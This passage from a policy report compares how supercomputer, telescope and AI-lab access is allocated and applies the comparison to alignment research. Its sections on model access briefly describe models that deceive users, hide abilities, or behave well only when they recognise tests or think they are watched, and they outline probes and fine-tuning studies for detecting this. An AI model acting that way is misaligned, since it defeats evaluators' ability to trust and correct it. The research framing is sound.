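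Berrill and colleagues report that 13 of 37 early-career applicants won awards in the 2026 round, while INCITE's announcement gives 14. Early-career projects received 16 per cent of the programme's time, compared with the 10 per cent reserved for them. On Frontier, they received about 7 million node-hours, compared with 3.7 million reserved. Because the group exceeded its reserved minimum, the reservation may have made little difference that year. It would matter more in a year like 2024, when panels rated only 61 per cent of early-career proposals as meritorious, compared with 89 per cent for 2026.

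Early-career researchers exceeded the minimum reserved for them, but only about 35 per cent of them succeeded. If all their proposals were new, as the eligibility rule implies, the success rate for other new proposals was about 51 per cent. The panels had rated nearly the same proportion of early-career proposals meritorious as of proposals overall, but that category is broad, and the early-career proposals may have been nearer the bottom of it. They may also have done worse in the readiness review. A protected share can keep a group from being excluded even if its members still succeed less often than other applicants.

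The track is easy to administer because anyone can check the date of an applicant's doctorate and the list of past project leaders, although a senior group could still name a junior member as its leader. Eligibility for a safety research pool would be much harder to determine, since reviewers would have to judge what the work was for and whether it might also make models more capable.

### Programme offices at NERSC

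NERSC divides its main pool of hours among the DOE programmes that pay for it. According to its 2026 call, each programme in the Office of Science has its own supply. Applicants choose a programme, and its managers evaluate the proposal and draw any award from that supply. A biologist therefore does not have to persuade a panel of physicists, and a surge of proposals from one programme's researchers does not automatically reduce another's supply, whereas it would under Webb's formula.

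Most awards go to teams that the Office of Science already funds. The programme manager can consider money and computer time together, which avoids the risk that one independent panel funds a project and another denies it computer time. Researchers without Office of Science funding may apply, but they have to show that their work interests a programme manager, and good work that fits no programme's mission has little chance.

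INCITE accepts projects regardless of who funds them or where the researchers live. Its panels keep open science from being judged by its usefulness to DOE, but DOE can still change the size of the pool or withhold approval. NERSC's managers protect the continuity of the department's own research, but this arrangement gives a few officials great influence over each field. A safety programme with its own pool and managers at a shared AI facility would not have to compete with capability programmes in every round. But its researchers would depend on managers who might share the facility's interest in stronger models, and on whoever set each programme's hours.

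### From an award to a running job

Before a successful INCITE applicant can use the computers at Oak Ridge, the project leader must sign an agreement, staff must check whether export controls apply, and the leader's institution needs a contract with the laboratory. Every collaborator's institution also needs its own agreement, and INCITE warns that an institution's delay in signing may put the award at risk. Approval to enter the laboratory's personnel system can take 15 days or more, and takes 15 to 35 days for foreign participants. The facility's accounts staff guide the project leader through this paperwork. INCITE also assigns each project a specialist from the facility, usually with a doctorate, who gives scientific and technical help.

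Even then, the team has a budget of hours but no scheduled time. It submits jobs to a queue, where they wait for enough free nodes. ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* bases priority on the type of project, the size and length of the job, and whether the project has hours left. Large jobs get higher priority, and those submitted to Aurora by Sunday evening get a further boost at the start of most weeks. At Oak Ridge, INCITE and ALCC projects have high priority and projects from the director's reserve have medium priority, so jobs using reserve time may wait longer.

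Summit's rules strongly favoured large jobs in 2019, according to ORNL, the laboratory that housed it. Jobs on at least 922 of its 4,608 nodes entered the queue as if they had already waited ten days, and those on at least 2,765 nodes as if they had waited fifteen. Smaller jobs received no credit. Summit accepted jobs on a single node, but it stopped those on 45 nodes or fewer after two hours, while the largest could run for 24. Researchers with small experiments that took many hours had to save their progress and rejoin the queue repeatedly.

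The policy makes sense because very few machines can run the largest jobs, and small jobs can run elsewhere. But it makes a node-hour less useful to some projects than to others. Safety researchers often need to run many short experiments, using each result to design the next. At a facility with such rules, they could have a generous allocation and still spend most of the year waiting for their jobs to run.

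A team that uses up its hours can usually continue at low priority. On Aurora, though, INCITE and ALCC jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine can stay in the regular queues until the team has used 125 per cent of its award. This applies for the first 11 months of the team's allocation year. Teams that start quickly benefit most, because more spare time is available before other teams catch up.

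### Taking back unused hours

Unused hours on a supercomputer cannot be saved for later. If many teams leave their work until the end of the year, the machine may sit partly idle in spring and have unmanageable queues in winter. The facilities therefore take back unused time from projects that are slow to use it. The table compares ALCC's reductions for 2026–27 (DOE Office of Science, *Allocation Reduction Information*) with the standing policy for INCITE projects at Oak Ridge (OLCF).

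| Pool | Date | Allocation used so far | Unused hours taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | under 10% | 25% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | 10 to 25% | 15% |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | under 25% | 50% |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | 25 to 50% | 25% |
| INCITE at Oak Ridge | 1 May | under 10% | up to 30% |
| INCITE at Oak Ridge | 1 May | 10 to 15% | up to 15% |
| INCITE at Oak Ridge | 1 September | under 10% | up to 75% |
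| INCITE at Oak Ridge | 1 September | 10 to 33% | up to 50% |
| INCITE at Oak Ridge | 1 September | 33 to 50% | up to 33% |

Suppose an ALCC team wins a million node-hours starting in July but has trouble with its software. By 1 November it has used 80,000, so it loses a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000. By 1 March it has used 150,000 in total and has 620,000 left, of which it loses half. That leaves 310,000 to use in the last four months, so the team ends up with 460,000 of its original million node-hours.

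The thresholds are fairly lenient, since a team working at a steady pace would have used a third of its hours by November and two thirds by March. ALCC sends a warning two weeks before each reduction and considers written requests for exemption. INCITE's managers must talk to the project leader before they take any hours away. But delays outside the team's control, such as a slow contract or a long queue, reduce its usage as much as poor planning does. Oak Ridge also stops accepting jobs from a project whose quarterly report is a month late, and after three months it suspends the logins of everyone on the project.

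NERSC is more lenient with projects that start slowly. Under the 2024 schedule in NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, teams could forecast their quarterly use in their applications. A team that fell behind its forecast lost half of the shortfall. For example, a team that had planned to use 250 node-hours by April but had used 50 lost 100. A team that had forecast a summer start lost nothing in spring.

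The programmes also differ in where the recovered hours go. NERSC returns them to the DOE programme that granted them, and ALCC redistributes them among its own projects. INCITE's rules allow the facilities to reassign them to "other research teams" and don't require that hours taken from an early-career project go to another one. At a shared AI facility, a rule like INCITE's could let hours move from slow safety projects to capability research during the year, even if the safety pool's official share never changed.

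## Fast decisions for urgent requests

Some research loses its value if it has to wait for an annual round. An exploding star fades, and an epidemic spreads while reviewers are still reading proposals. Many facilities therefore run faster routes alongside their main competitions. In March 2020, the owners of many of the world's largest supercomputers set up a new route of this kind to provide computing time to researchers working on COVID-19.

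### A shared pool in under two weeks

IBM and other supercomputing specialists began discussing a joint effort on 11 March. IBM took the idea to the White House on 17 March, the president announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March, and its website opened the next day. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March. This timeline comes from *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), which was written by people who helped to run the consortium.

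The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and DOE's national laboratories. Membership later grew to 43, with computing centres in Japan, South Korea and Europe. The members signed no contracts with each other. Each agreed to a short statement that it would provide machines and expertise free of charge, at its own risk, and would not try to influence the others.

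The members' machines had a combined capacity of more than 600 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). This figure measures the size of the machines rather than how much time their owners lent. The machine list on the consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, counts all 200 petaflops of the Summit supercomputer, which other scientists were also using. When Japan's Fugaku joined, DOE was still waiting to hear how much of it the projects could use, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). The consortium never connected its members' accounting systems, so it lacked data on the hours its projects used.

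Each member decided how much computing time to give. NERSC initially set aside up to 1.25 million node-hours on Cori, the machine it had before Perlmutter. NASA gave all the time it reserves for national priorities outside its own mission.

### Two committees and a few days

The consortium started so quickly partly because it borrowed a National Science Foundation application system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for supercomputer time. A committee of scientists judged each proposal on its potential benefit to the COVID-19 response, its feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience with such machines and the resources it would need. A second committee, made up of the members that supplied the machines, then matched approved projects to suitable computers, though researchers could request a particular one.

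According to NERSC, review and matching took one to two days. A project leader then had to complete the host's usual procedure for new users, the only step that required a signed agreement. The organisers expected this to be slow, but the hosts' staff gave it priority and typically finished in a day or two. Thomas Cheatham's team at the University of Utah applied on the last Sunday of March and had approval on Tuesday. Cheatham, who had won large awards of computer time before, told Nextgov that both the size of the award and the consortium's "ready and immediate access" helped.

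By 1 July 2020 the consortium had received at least 148 proposals, approved 78 and started 68. By the time it closed to new requests in May 2022, it had reviewed more than 200 and supported more than 115. About half of the proposals succeeded, a rate similar to INCITE's, so the committees decided quickly while still rejecting many proposals.

Most of the demand came early. The Department of Energy dates the fiftieth proposal to 15 April and the hundredth to 9 May. If each review had taken five months, no proposal that arrived by 1 July would have had an answer before late August.

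Applicants normally wait five months at PRACE, a partnership of 26 countries that gives scientists access to Europe's largest supercomputers. In March 2020, PRACE opened its own fast track for COVID-19 research, and its reviewers needed only a few days. *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (López, Del Debbio and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fast track received 80 applications in four months and accepted fewer than half. The accepted projects shared half a billion core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core used for one hour) over six months. An ordinary PRACE call awards about 2.5 billion over twelve months, so the fast track awarded computing time at about 40 per cent of the ordinary monthly rate.

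### What quick review misses

PRACE's committee avoided awarding time for the same work twice. López and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the first proposal on a topic over the most mature one. In an ordinary round, reviewers can compare all the proposals on a topic side by side. A committee that decides within days has to judge each proposal before later ones arrive. If a mediocre plan to screen drug compounds arrives in the first week and a much better one in the fifth, the committee may already have awarded the time to the first.

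The fast track also attracted what López and colleagues call opportunistic science, from researchers who saw an easy way to get a lot of computer time. The committee rejected such proposals or sent them to the ordinary call. It supported only six of the 17 proposals to screen drug compounds by computer, partly because it required a plan to test the results in a laboratory. An urgent pool for AI safety research would need a similar check to keep out capability projects.

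PRACE used no more than three reviewers per proposal, and some proposals had none. An average of three opinions is much less reliable than an average of ten, the number ALMA collects. Reviewers may agree more readily on whether a project will help in an emergency than on which galaxy deserves observing time, but fast decisions are probably still noisier.

### Results, and who paid for them

By the end of 2021 the American consortium's projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. One team used Summit and Google's computers to look for drugs that might work against the virus, and two of the compounds it identified went into clinical trials. Another simulated air flow in a ventilator shared between patients and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation.

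Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on patient care had the shortest path to saving lives but did less well than basic research. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily obtain patient data and had few links to front-line medicine. López and colleagues similarly noticed that epidemiologists in Europe might have produced useful answers quickly, but their software was less ready for large machines. These gaps evidently held the groups back more than any shortage of computer time.

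Both assessments come from people involved in the schemes, and neither estimates what the same researchers would have achieved otherwise. López and colleagues concede that the fast track's effect is hard to measure.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for future emergencies, acknowledges that the shift to pandemic research delayed other scientists' projects and added to staff workload, but it does not say by how much. Barbara Helland and Manish Parashar, who helped write the plan, had also helped run the consortium, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper by computing researchers, criticizes the consortium for being improvised and taking a lot of effort to set up at a time when any delay could be critical.

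The council proposed a standing reserve instead. Experience at US agencies suggested that the agencies would need about 20 per cent more capacity than they normally use. The extra machines would do ordinary work until an emergency, when their owners would have to hand over a much larger part of the whole system. A permanent office and shared software would cost an estimated $4 million a year, and staff would rehearse at least once a year. A separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve and allocating its time, so that the office running it could not set its own criteria for an emergency.

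Such a reserve would protect ordinary users only if an emergency needed no more than the extra capacity. It would also be hard to defend in years without emergencies. Researchers using the extra machines would come to depend on them, and a budget office might see the machines as surplus.

### Discretionary time, planned interruptions and rapid access

Telescopes have long had faster ways to allocate time for urgent requests. The Webb telescope's rules have let the director keep up to 10 per cent of observing time for requests outside the annual competition. A team that discovers something unexpected can apply at any time of year, and the director decides after taking advice.

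Discretionary time does not have to go to urgent requests. Webb's Rocky Worlds programme looks for atmospheres on rocky planets around small, cool stars. A working group proposed it in 2024 and suggested about 500 hours, more than two and a half times the largest award of main observing time in Cycle 5. It would have been hard for any panel to fit that in. The director's reserve made the programme possible, but those hours were then unavailable for unexpected requests, and the institute's leadership and its advisers, rather than competing applicants, chose the topic.

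Webb uses target-of-opportunity observations for events that astronomers expect but whose timing they cannot predict. A team proposes in the ordinary round to observe, for example, the next nearby supernova of a certain type. If the panel approves, the team waits for a suitable explosion and then requests an interruption to the telescope's schedule, which can happen within days. The observation can be fast without skipping merit review because reviewers have already assessed the proposal. These projects have no reserved share of telescope hours.

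Synchrotrons also differ in how much review they skip for rapid-access proposals. NSLS-II puts these proposals through the same staff check and outside panels as ordinary ones. The rolling system being tested at PETRA III would speed up every request without anyone having to decide which are urgent.

The Italian supercomputing centre CINECA keeps its decisions simple by making small awards. *ELIXIR-IT HPC@CINECA* describes a scientific and technical board that considers bioinformatics projects in order of arrival until the year's budget of just over a million core-hours runs out. The standard award is 50,000 core-hours for six months, so the budget covers about 20 awards. An ordinary PRACE project uses at least 35 million core-hours, or 700 times as much, so a wrong decision there wastes far more.

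| Route | Capacity | Time to a decision | Further wait for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 consortium | Set by each member | 1 to 2 days, including matching | Usually 1 to 2 days |
| PRACE fast track | 500 million core-hours | A few days for review | About a week to allocate time |
| CINECA bioinformatics programme | Just over 1 million core-hours a year | Up to 7 working days | Up to 7 working days |
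| Webb, Cycle 5 main round | About 8,000 hours | 149 days | At least 110 days |

A cap on the size of each award is probably the best protection against a hasty or biased director, because it limits the harm without slowing the decision. The whole reserve also needs a cap, or managers could move a growing share of facility time out of open competition. The 500-hour Rocky Worlds survey suggests that large discretionary awards need a separate procedure with more advice, since a survey of that size can wait for it.

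Publishing a list of awards lets outsiders check for favouritism. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium (2021) posted dated summaries of its projects, including one that tested existing drugs against new variants of the virus. A list of awards leaves out rejected applicants, so a facility could also publish the number of requests, the time each decision took and the reasons for rejection.

Users can check on the director after the fact. Webb's users' committee normally meets twice a year, and in December 2025 it heard about Rocky Worlds and changes to the rules on discretionary time (Cowing, 2026, *JWST Users Committee Meeting*). However, the committee only advises and cannot give back hours the telescope has already used.

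### Review time and the turnover of AI models

About 37 weeks separated Webb's Cycle 5 deadline from its first observations. Reviewers and the director took 21 of those weeks, and the other 16 passed between the announcement of results and the start of the cycle. STScI's *JWST Cycle 6* schedules a similar gap in 2027. Faster review alone would therefore still leave a long wait. A team that has its idea just after a deadline also waits nearly a year for the next one.

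AI models change much faster than that. Epoch AI found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about five times between a Webb-style deadline and the first experiment. A researcher who applied to study the most capable model would start work after several others had overtaken it.

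A model can still be useful for research after a newer one surpasses it, and the newer model may share its faults. The harm from the delay depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

Delay would ruin most work meant to inform a decision about a particular model. If a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, a safety test approved after 21 weeks cannot affect the release. Approval would also come too late if a model unexpectedly started to deceive its testers and engineers needed to know why before they continued training. Researchers who want to watch a behaviour emerge during training have to start on time, unless staff save copies of the model as it trains. Researchers also cannot compare an old model with its replacement if the developer withdraws the old one first.

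Much other alignment research could wait for an annual round. A team developing a way to interpret a model's internal activations can start with last year's model and check the method on a newer one later. Theoretical work and controlled experiments that train small models from scratch do not depend on who leads the index. A study of how deception changes across model generations may even benefit from waiting, because it will have more generations to compare. All of this assumes that the facility keeps its older models available to researchers.

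Reviewers could handle some urgent tests like target-of-opportunity observations, approving a test plan, a team and a limited number of accelerator-hours before the model exists. The team would begin when a model met a condition set in advance, such as completing training or passing a certain score on a test of hacking ability. This would work for dangers that researchers can anticipate. For others, someone would still need the authority to grant chips and model access within days.

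## How AI researchers now apply for compute and model access

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies often have to apply separately for computing time and model access. Governments offer time on public computers, and a few funders add computing credits to their grants for alignment research.

### Public computing in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot gives researchers and teachers in the United States computing time, data and access to AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates it, and federally funded computing centres and companies supply the resources. It began in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

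Applying to the NAIRR Pilot is much simpler than applying to INCITE. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal of at most three pages that researchers can submit at any time. At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider whether it fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the team is ready and experienced enough, whether the method is feasible, and whether the project needs the resources it requests. Successful applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. A smaller start-up award, for up to three months on one machine, takes no more than two weeks to review.

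Applicants calculate how much they need in GPU hours, tokens (the small pieces of text that companies count to measure use of their models), credits or dollars. As at the COVID-19 consortium, a separate matching committee, with a representative from every provider, then assigns resources to the approved projects. The committee may change the amount.

The pilot depends on what its providers choose to offer. In January 2026 the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were all "on pause", so a project that suited one of them could pass review and still get no capacity. The federally funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list have about 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation in total, and some also serve other NSF programmes.

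Safety research was more prominent when the NAIRR Pilot began. The pilot's first call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and its examples included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and assuring that they obey safety guarantees. Projects in other areas, such as health care, came second. By January 2026 the pilot had six focus areas. The first combined AI methods for scientific discovery with better interpretability, security and trust, and the other five covered subjects such as automation, sensitive data and workforce training. An alignment proposal still fits, but it now competes with many more projects that fit equally well. Fitting a focus area gives a proposal an advantage in review but does not guarantee it any computing time.

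In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with a partner in Texas. The operations centre will turn the pilot into a permanent service, run its website, train users and coordinate the providers, including more than 25 private partners by NSF's count. The award pays mainly for organisation and support, so the chips still have to come from elsewhere. Bruch links the centre to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, though interpretability, security and trust remain among NAIRR's aims.

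Simple applications may not be enough to spread access widely. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71 per cent of users on national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These figures mostly predate NAIRR, but NAIRR users still need time to write a proposal and colleagues who can run the software.

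### Public computing in Britain

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and a government department jointly award time on them. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. The last column of the table shows how many chips each award would keep running continuously.

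| Route | GPU hours per project | Period | Intended users | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | up to 3 months | Researchers in any UK organisation | about 5 |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | up to 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK companies | about 9 |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | UK teams working in the priority areas | about 6 to 320 |

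A full Gateway award therefore provides three months' use of about as many chips as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use at one time. It suits pilot experiments and newcomers. Under UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one staff member lightly reviews each Gateway application, and successful teams can expect access about a month after applying. The topics include algorithms that resist attack or explain their decisions, which would cover some safety research. Reviewers also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policies.

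The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. Five projects of the maximum size would have used 7 million of them. Applications closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start 38 days later, on 24 August. The wait between deadline and start at Webb is more than eight months.

AIRR uses distributed peer review for this call and applies the same penalty as ALMA for missing reviews. UKRI divides applicants into pools, each with its own budget of GPU hours. Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from other pools, which removes the incentive to mark down rivals.

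Reviewers' scores place proposals in three tiers. The top tier receives time first, and UKRI can draw lots within it if there are too many proposals. UKRI then draws lots in the middle tier until the hours run out. Alison Hatt recommended a partial lottery of this kind. If each proposal gets five reviews and reviewers agree only as much as ALMA's do, the average score has a reliability of about 0.56, compared with 0.72 for ALMA's ten reviews and 0.33 for NAIRR's minimum of two. The draw allows for this noise in the scores and limits the influence of the officials who make the final decision, provided they respect the result.

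Lighter review saves a lot of work. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), based on interviews with the operators of British research computing services, found that two of the services, IRIS-SCRC and DiRAC, take months to complete each allocation cycle. Operators said that allocation reviews took about 60 to 100 person-hours. The paper identifies manual peer review, rather than hardware, as the main limit on expanding these services. Distributed review shifts much of that work from staff and committees to applicants, most of whom receive no allocation when competition is heavy.

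The project description in Isambard-AI's founding grant, dated October 2023, says that the machine should support research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, "particularly AI safety". But safety was not among the six priority areas in the 2026 open call, which were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. An alignment team could apply under the first, which includes new algorithms, but reviewers scored proposals on four criteria, one of which was fit with the priorities. A team studying whether models deceive their users would therefore have to present its work as a contribution to scientific discovery.

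The UK government did set aside some capacity for safety work. Its compute roadmap promised a dedicated AIRR track to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to control them. The institute allocates this capacity itself, so its staff do not have to compete with fusion researchers, but outside alignment researchers benefit only if it shares the track.

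Winners of the open call have less secure access, because UKRI and the department can pause it, with as much notice as possible, to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. A three-month pause in a six-month project could ruin an experiment, even one the reviewers had ranked first.

### European supercomputers

The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools money from the European Commission, 35 states and private partners to build supercomputers. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes the access rules EuroHPC adopted in December 2023. The rules created a new route for AI projects, which could receive up to 20 per cent of the time on machines with AI chips. The route was meant mainly for public bodies and companies, especially small companies. Since July 2024, EuroHPC's rules have also provided for AI Factories, centres that combine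 supercomputers with data and technical help for people who build AI models.

Few large AI projects had used EuroHPC's machines by September 2023. EuroHPC had received 120 AI-related applications since 2021, but 90 were for small awards to test or develop software. Of the 30 larger requests, eight had led to running projects.

Bas and Acelas argued that Europe's public machines were too small and too widely shared to train models that could compete with those of the leading companies. They thought the machines could do more good in areas that companies neglect, including speculative safety research. They recommended lowering the minimum size of AI projects so that more researchers could apply. They also wanted the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, to have a discretionary compute fund for research and evaluations. Their proposal suggests that the office had no such fund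 in 2024.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund dedicated to alignment research that launched in summer 2025 with £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

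The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain more clearly how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. That was about 59 per cent of the shortlist. The overall success rate was at most 7.5 per cent, slightly lower than in Webb's Cycle 5.

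Helping applicants with their proposals before the final decision has advantages over Webb's rule that panels must accept or reject a request as it stands. A mathematician who has never worked on alignment may have a useful idea but not know how to connect it to AI systems. The winning projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics, so the fund has evidently attracted people from outside the field. But the institute's staff have views about which approaches are promising, and applicants who want the money have good reason to follow their advice.

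Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI says the funders may consider larger ones. If the first 60 projects had used the whole £27 million, they would have received an average of £450,000 each. The actual average was probably lower, since the government announced a second round at the same time.

The project can also give its researchers cloud computing and credits for querying companies' models. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud service. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, the full £5 million would buy 2.5 million hours, or about 42,000 for each of the 60 projects, enough to run nearly five GPUs continuously for a year. A theorist may need almost none, while a team that trains models may need several times the average. The 2.5 million hours would be less than a third of what AIRR offered in its 2026 open call.

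A single Alignment Project award can cover both salaries and computing, whereas AIRR's winners risk getting a million GPU hours and having nobody to use them. The project can also give alignment research its own pool without asking reviewers to compare it with fusion or medicine. The size of that pool still depends on governments, companies and charities, which may not renew their contributions.

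### What the companies offer

Researchers can use public computers to run open-weight models, whose makers have published the weights. If a company has not published a model's weights, researchers need its help to study the model. Lavinda's study of academic access programmes included six from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Programme | Company | Form of award | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher Access Program | OpenAI | Credits | 1 year |
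| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI | Seats | Not stated |
| External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic | Credits | Not stated |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Anthropic | Seats | 1 year |
| AI for Science project credits | Anthropic | Credits | Not stated |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Mixed | 1 year, or about half a year for high-risk work |

Credits pay for requests that a researcher's software sends to a model. A seat is an account in a company's ordinary product. Neither by itself lets a researcher see a model's weights. Several of the programmes aim to help scientists use AI in their own fields, and Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups. A chemist using a model to search the literature and an alignment researcher testing whether the same model lies may therefore receive the same kind of account.

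The AI company supplying the model decides who receives an award and controls the account they use. Researchers who want outside review can apply to NAIRR, which lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its model suppliers, but those suppliers also have representatives on the matching committee.

### Queries, fine-tuning and internals

Different alignment questions require different levels of access. With queries alone, a researcher can measure what a model does: whether it gives dangerous instructions, flatters users who are wrong, or behaves differently when a prompt suggests that nobody is watching. The number of queries matters because some failures are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases, the probability that n independent queries all miss the behaviour is

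(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 queries, a researcher who sends 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 queries. A small credit award may therefore cover enough queries to show that a model fails often, but too few to show that it fails rarely. The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, even a million queries may reveal no failures.

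Fine-tuning lets researchers change a model and see what happens. In one experiment, researchers train a model on a few hundred harmful examples and check how quickly its safety training wears off. In another, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and a second team tries to discover it. Fine-tuning can also help show whether a model has been hiding an ability, because a little training may bring out skills it failed to show when asked. Where a company offers fine-tuning, researchers can send in examples and get back a changed model to query, while the weights stay on the company's machines. But a company that screens training data for misuse could easily block an experiment that teaches a model to deceive.

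Access to a model's internals is necessary for many questions about why it behaves as it does. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a model that makes a false claim also represents the claim internally as false. The researcher records the model's activations, a list of numbers h, while it reads many true and false statements, and then fits weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b

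is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. This simple classifier is called a probe. If the model later asserts something for which the probe gives a clearly negative value, that is some evidence of a lie rather than a mistake. The probe may instead have learned some other difference between the two sets of statements, such as their wording. To check, the researcher can change the activations in the direction of w and see whether the model's answers change too. That requires permission to alter the model's computation as well as to record it.

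| Access | What a researcher can do | Example of an alignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | How often does the model deceive users? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further and query the result | Does its safety training survive further training? |
| Internals | Record and change activations, and inspect weights | Does it represent its own false claims as false? |

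Open-weight models allow all three levels. A team with an AIRR award can download one, retrain it and record every activation without asking its maker. Such models are often enough for developing methods, but they are less useful for finding out whether a company's newest model is safe, because that model may be more capable and may have been trained differently. Public compute and company access are therefore only partial substitutes for each other. An outside team that can only query a model cannot see what happens inside it, however many GPU hours the team has.

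### From an award to permission

Lavinda's study also shows how little outsiders can learn about these programmes from public documents. Lavinda collected the terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. To qualify, a programme had to offer advanced models or computing suitable for AI, name academic or nonprofit researchers as intended users, publish its terms, and either still be open or be likely to have another round. Ten qualified: the six company programmes above, NAIRR, two university schemes and one run by a consortium in Connecticut. Lavinda excluded three of the other five because their deadlines had passed, and two because their pages did not explicitly mention AI.

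Lavinda wrote a list of ten features to record, such as who could apply, who was liable for misuse and how long access lasted. After a trial on three programmes, the list was revised once and then kept fixed. Two AI-assisted passes then coded all ten programmes from the same saved documents, without access to each other's results.

The two passes agreed perfectly on the form and length of the award and on whether a programme restricted the type of institution. They agreed much less on matters that required interpretation. One pass recorded 54 eligibility conditions and the other 37, mainly because a form with several parts can count as one condition or as many. The passes agreed for only five programmes on whether the winner of an award could use it as intended without further action by an employer. Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

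This weak agreement affects the study's most striking result, that eight or nine of the ten programmes did not establish a direct path from award to use. The figure combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Only one of the 20 judgements across the two passes was a confirmed obstacle, for Anthropic's team plan for scientists, and in the other pass the same case was rated only as possible. The University of Toronto's credit scheme was the only programme rated free of the problem in both passes. The study therefore shows that public terms are often vague, but gives little evidence of how often researchers are stopped.

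Unclear responsibility may matter more. Five or seven programmes, depending on the pass, did not say who was accountable for how the award was used or for the people added to it. A university's lawyers would reasonably want to know this before approving students' accounts. In Lavinda's case, the request covered only public or unrestricted information, but the university had still not replied when the paper appeared.

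Telescopes rarely cause this difficulty, because astronomers can use the data without connecting the telescope to their university's network. AI companies could ease the paperwork as staff at national supercomputers do, by offering standard terms that many universities could each approve once. Universities could name the person who decides and set a deadline for the decision.

### Sensitive models and the companies' interest in the results

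Access to a model's weights carries a risk that telescope time does not, because someone who copies the weights can run the model anywhere and the owner cannot take the copy back. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict access to internals, even for excellent projects. They also have a commercial reason, since the weights are among their most valuable property. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason led to a refusal.

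One solution is to let researchers work with the model where it is. NAIRR already includes a secure computing environment where researchers can analyse confidential federal data. A company or shared facility could keep model weights in a similar environment and have staff check what leaves it. Research would be slower, because each new idea might need another check, and a large file of activations could itself reveal something about the model. The delays would be a serious drawback for interpretability research, where people often look at hundreds of results before they know what to test.

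Vetting applicants can conflict with selecting projects on merit. Some NAIRR resources require US citizenship, although most do not. Anthropic's scheme for the life sciences verifies organisations and grants shorter access for high-risk work. An international facility would have to reconcile such checks with the principle, common at physics laboratories, that nationality should not affect who gets time. It could at least make the two decisions separately, so that reviewers judge the project without seeing the security file and an applicant who fails the security check knows the science was not the reason.

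Publication raises a similar conflict. NAIRR requires researchers to make their results openly available, but publishing the details of a reliable way around a model's safeguards could do harm if the company has not yet fixed the problem. A short delay, with a limit set before the work begins, would deal with most such cases. Without a limit, a company could call an embarrassing result dangerous and postpone its publication indefinitely.

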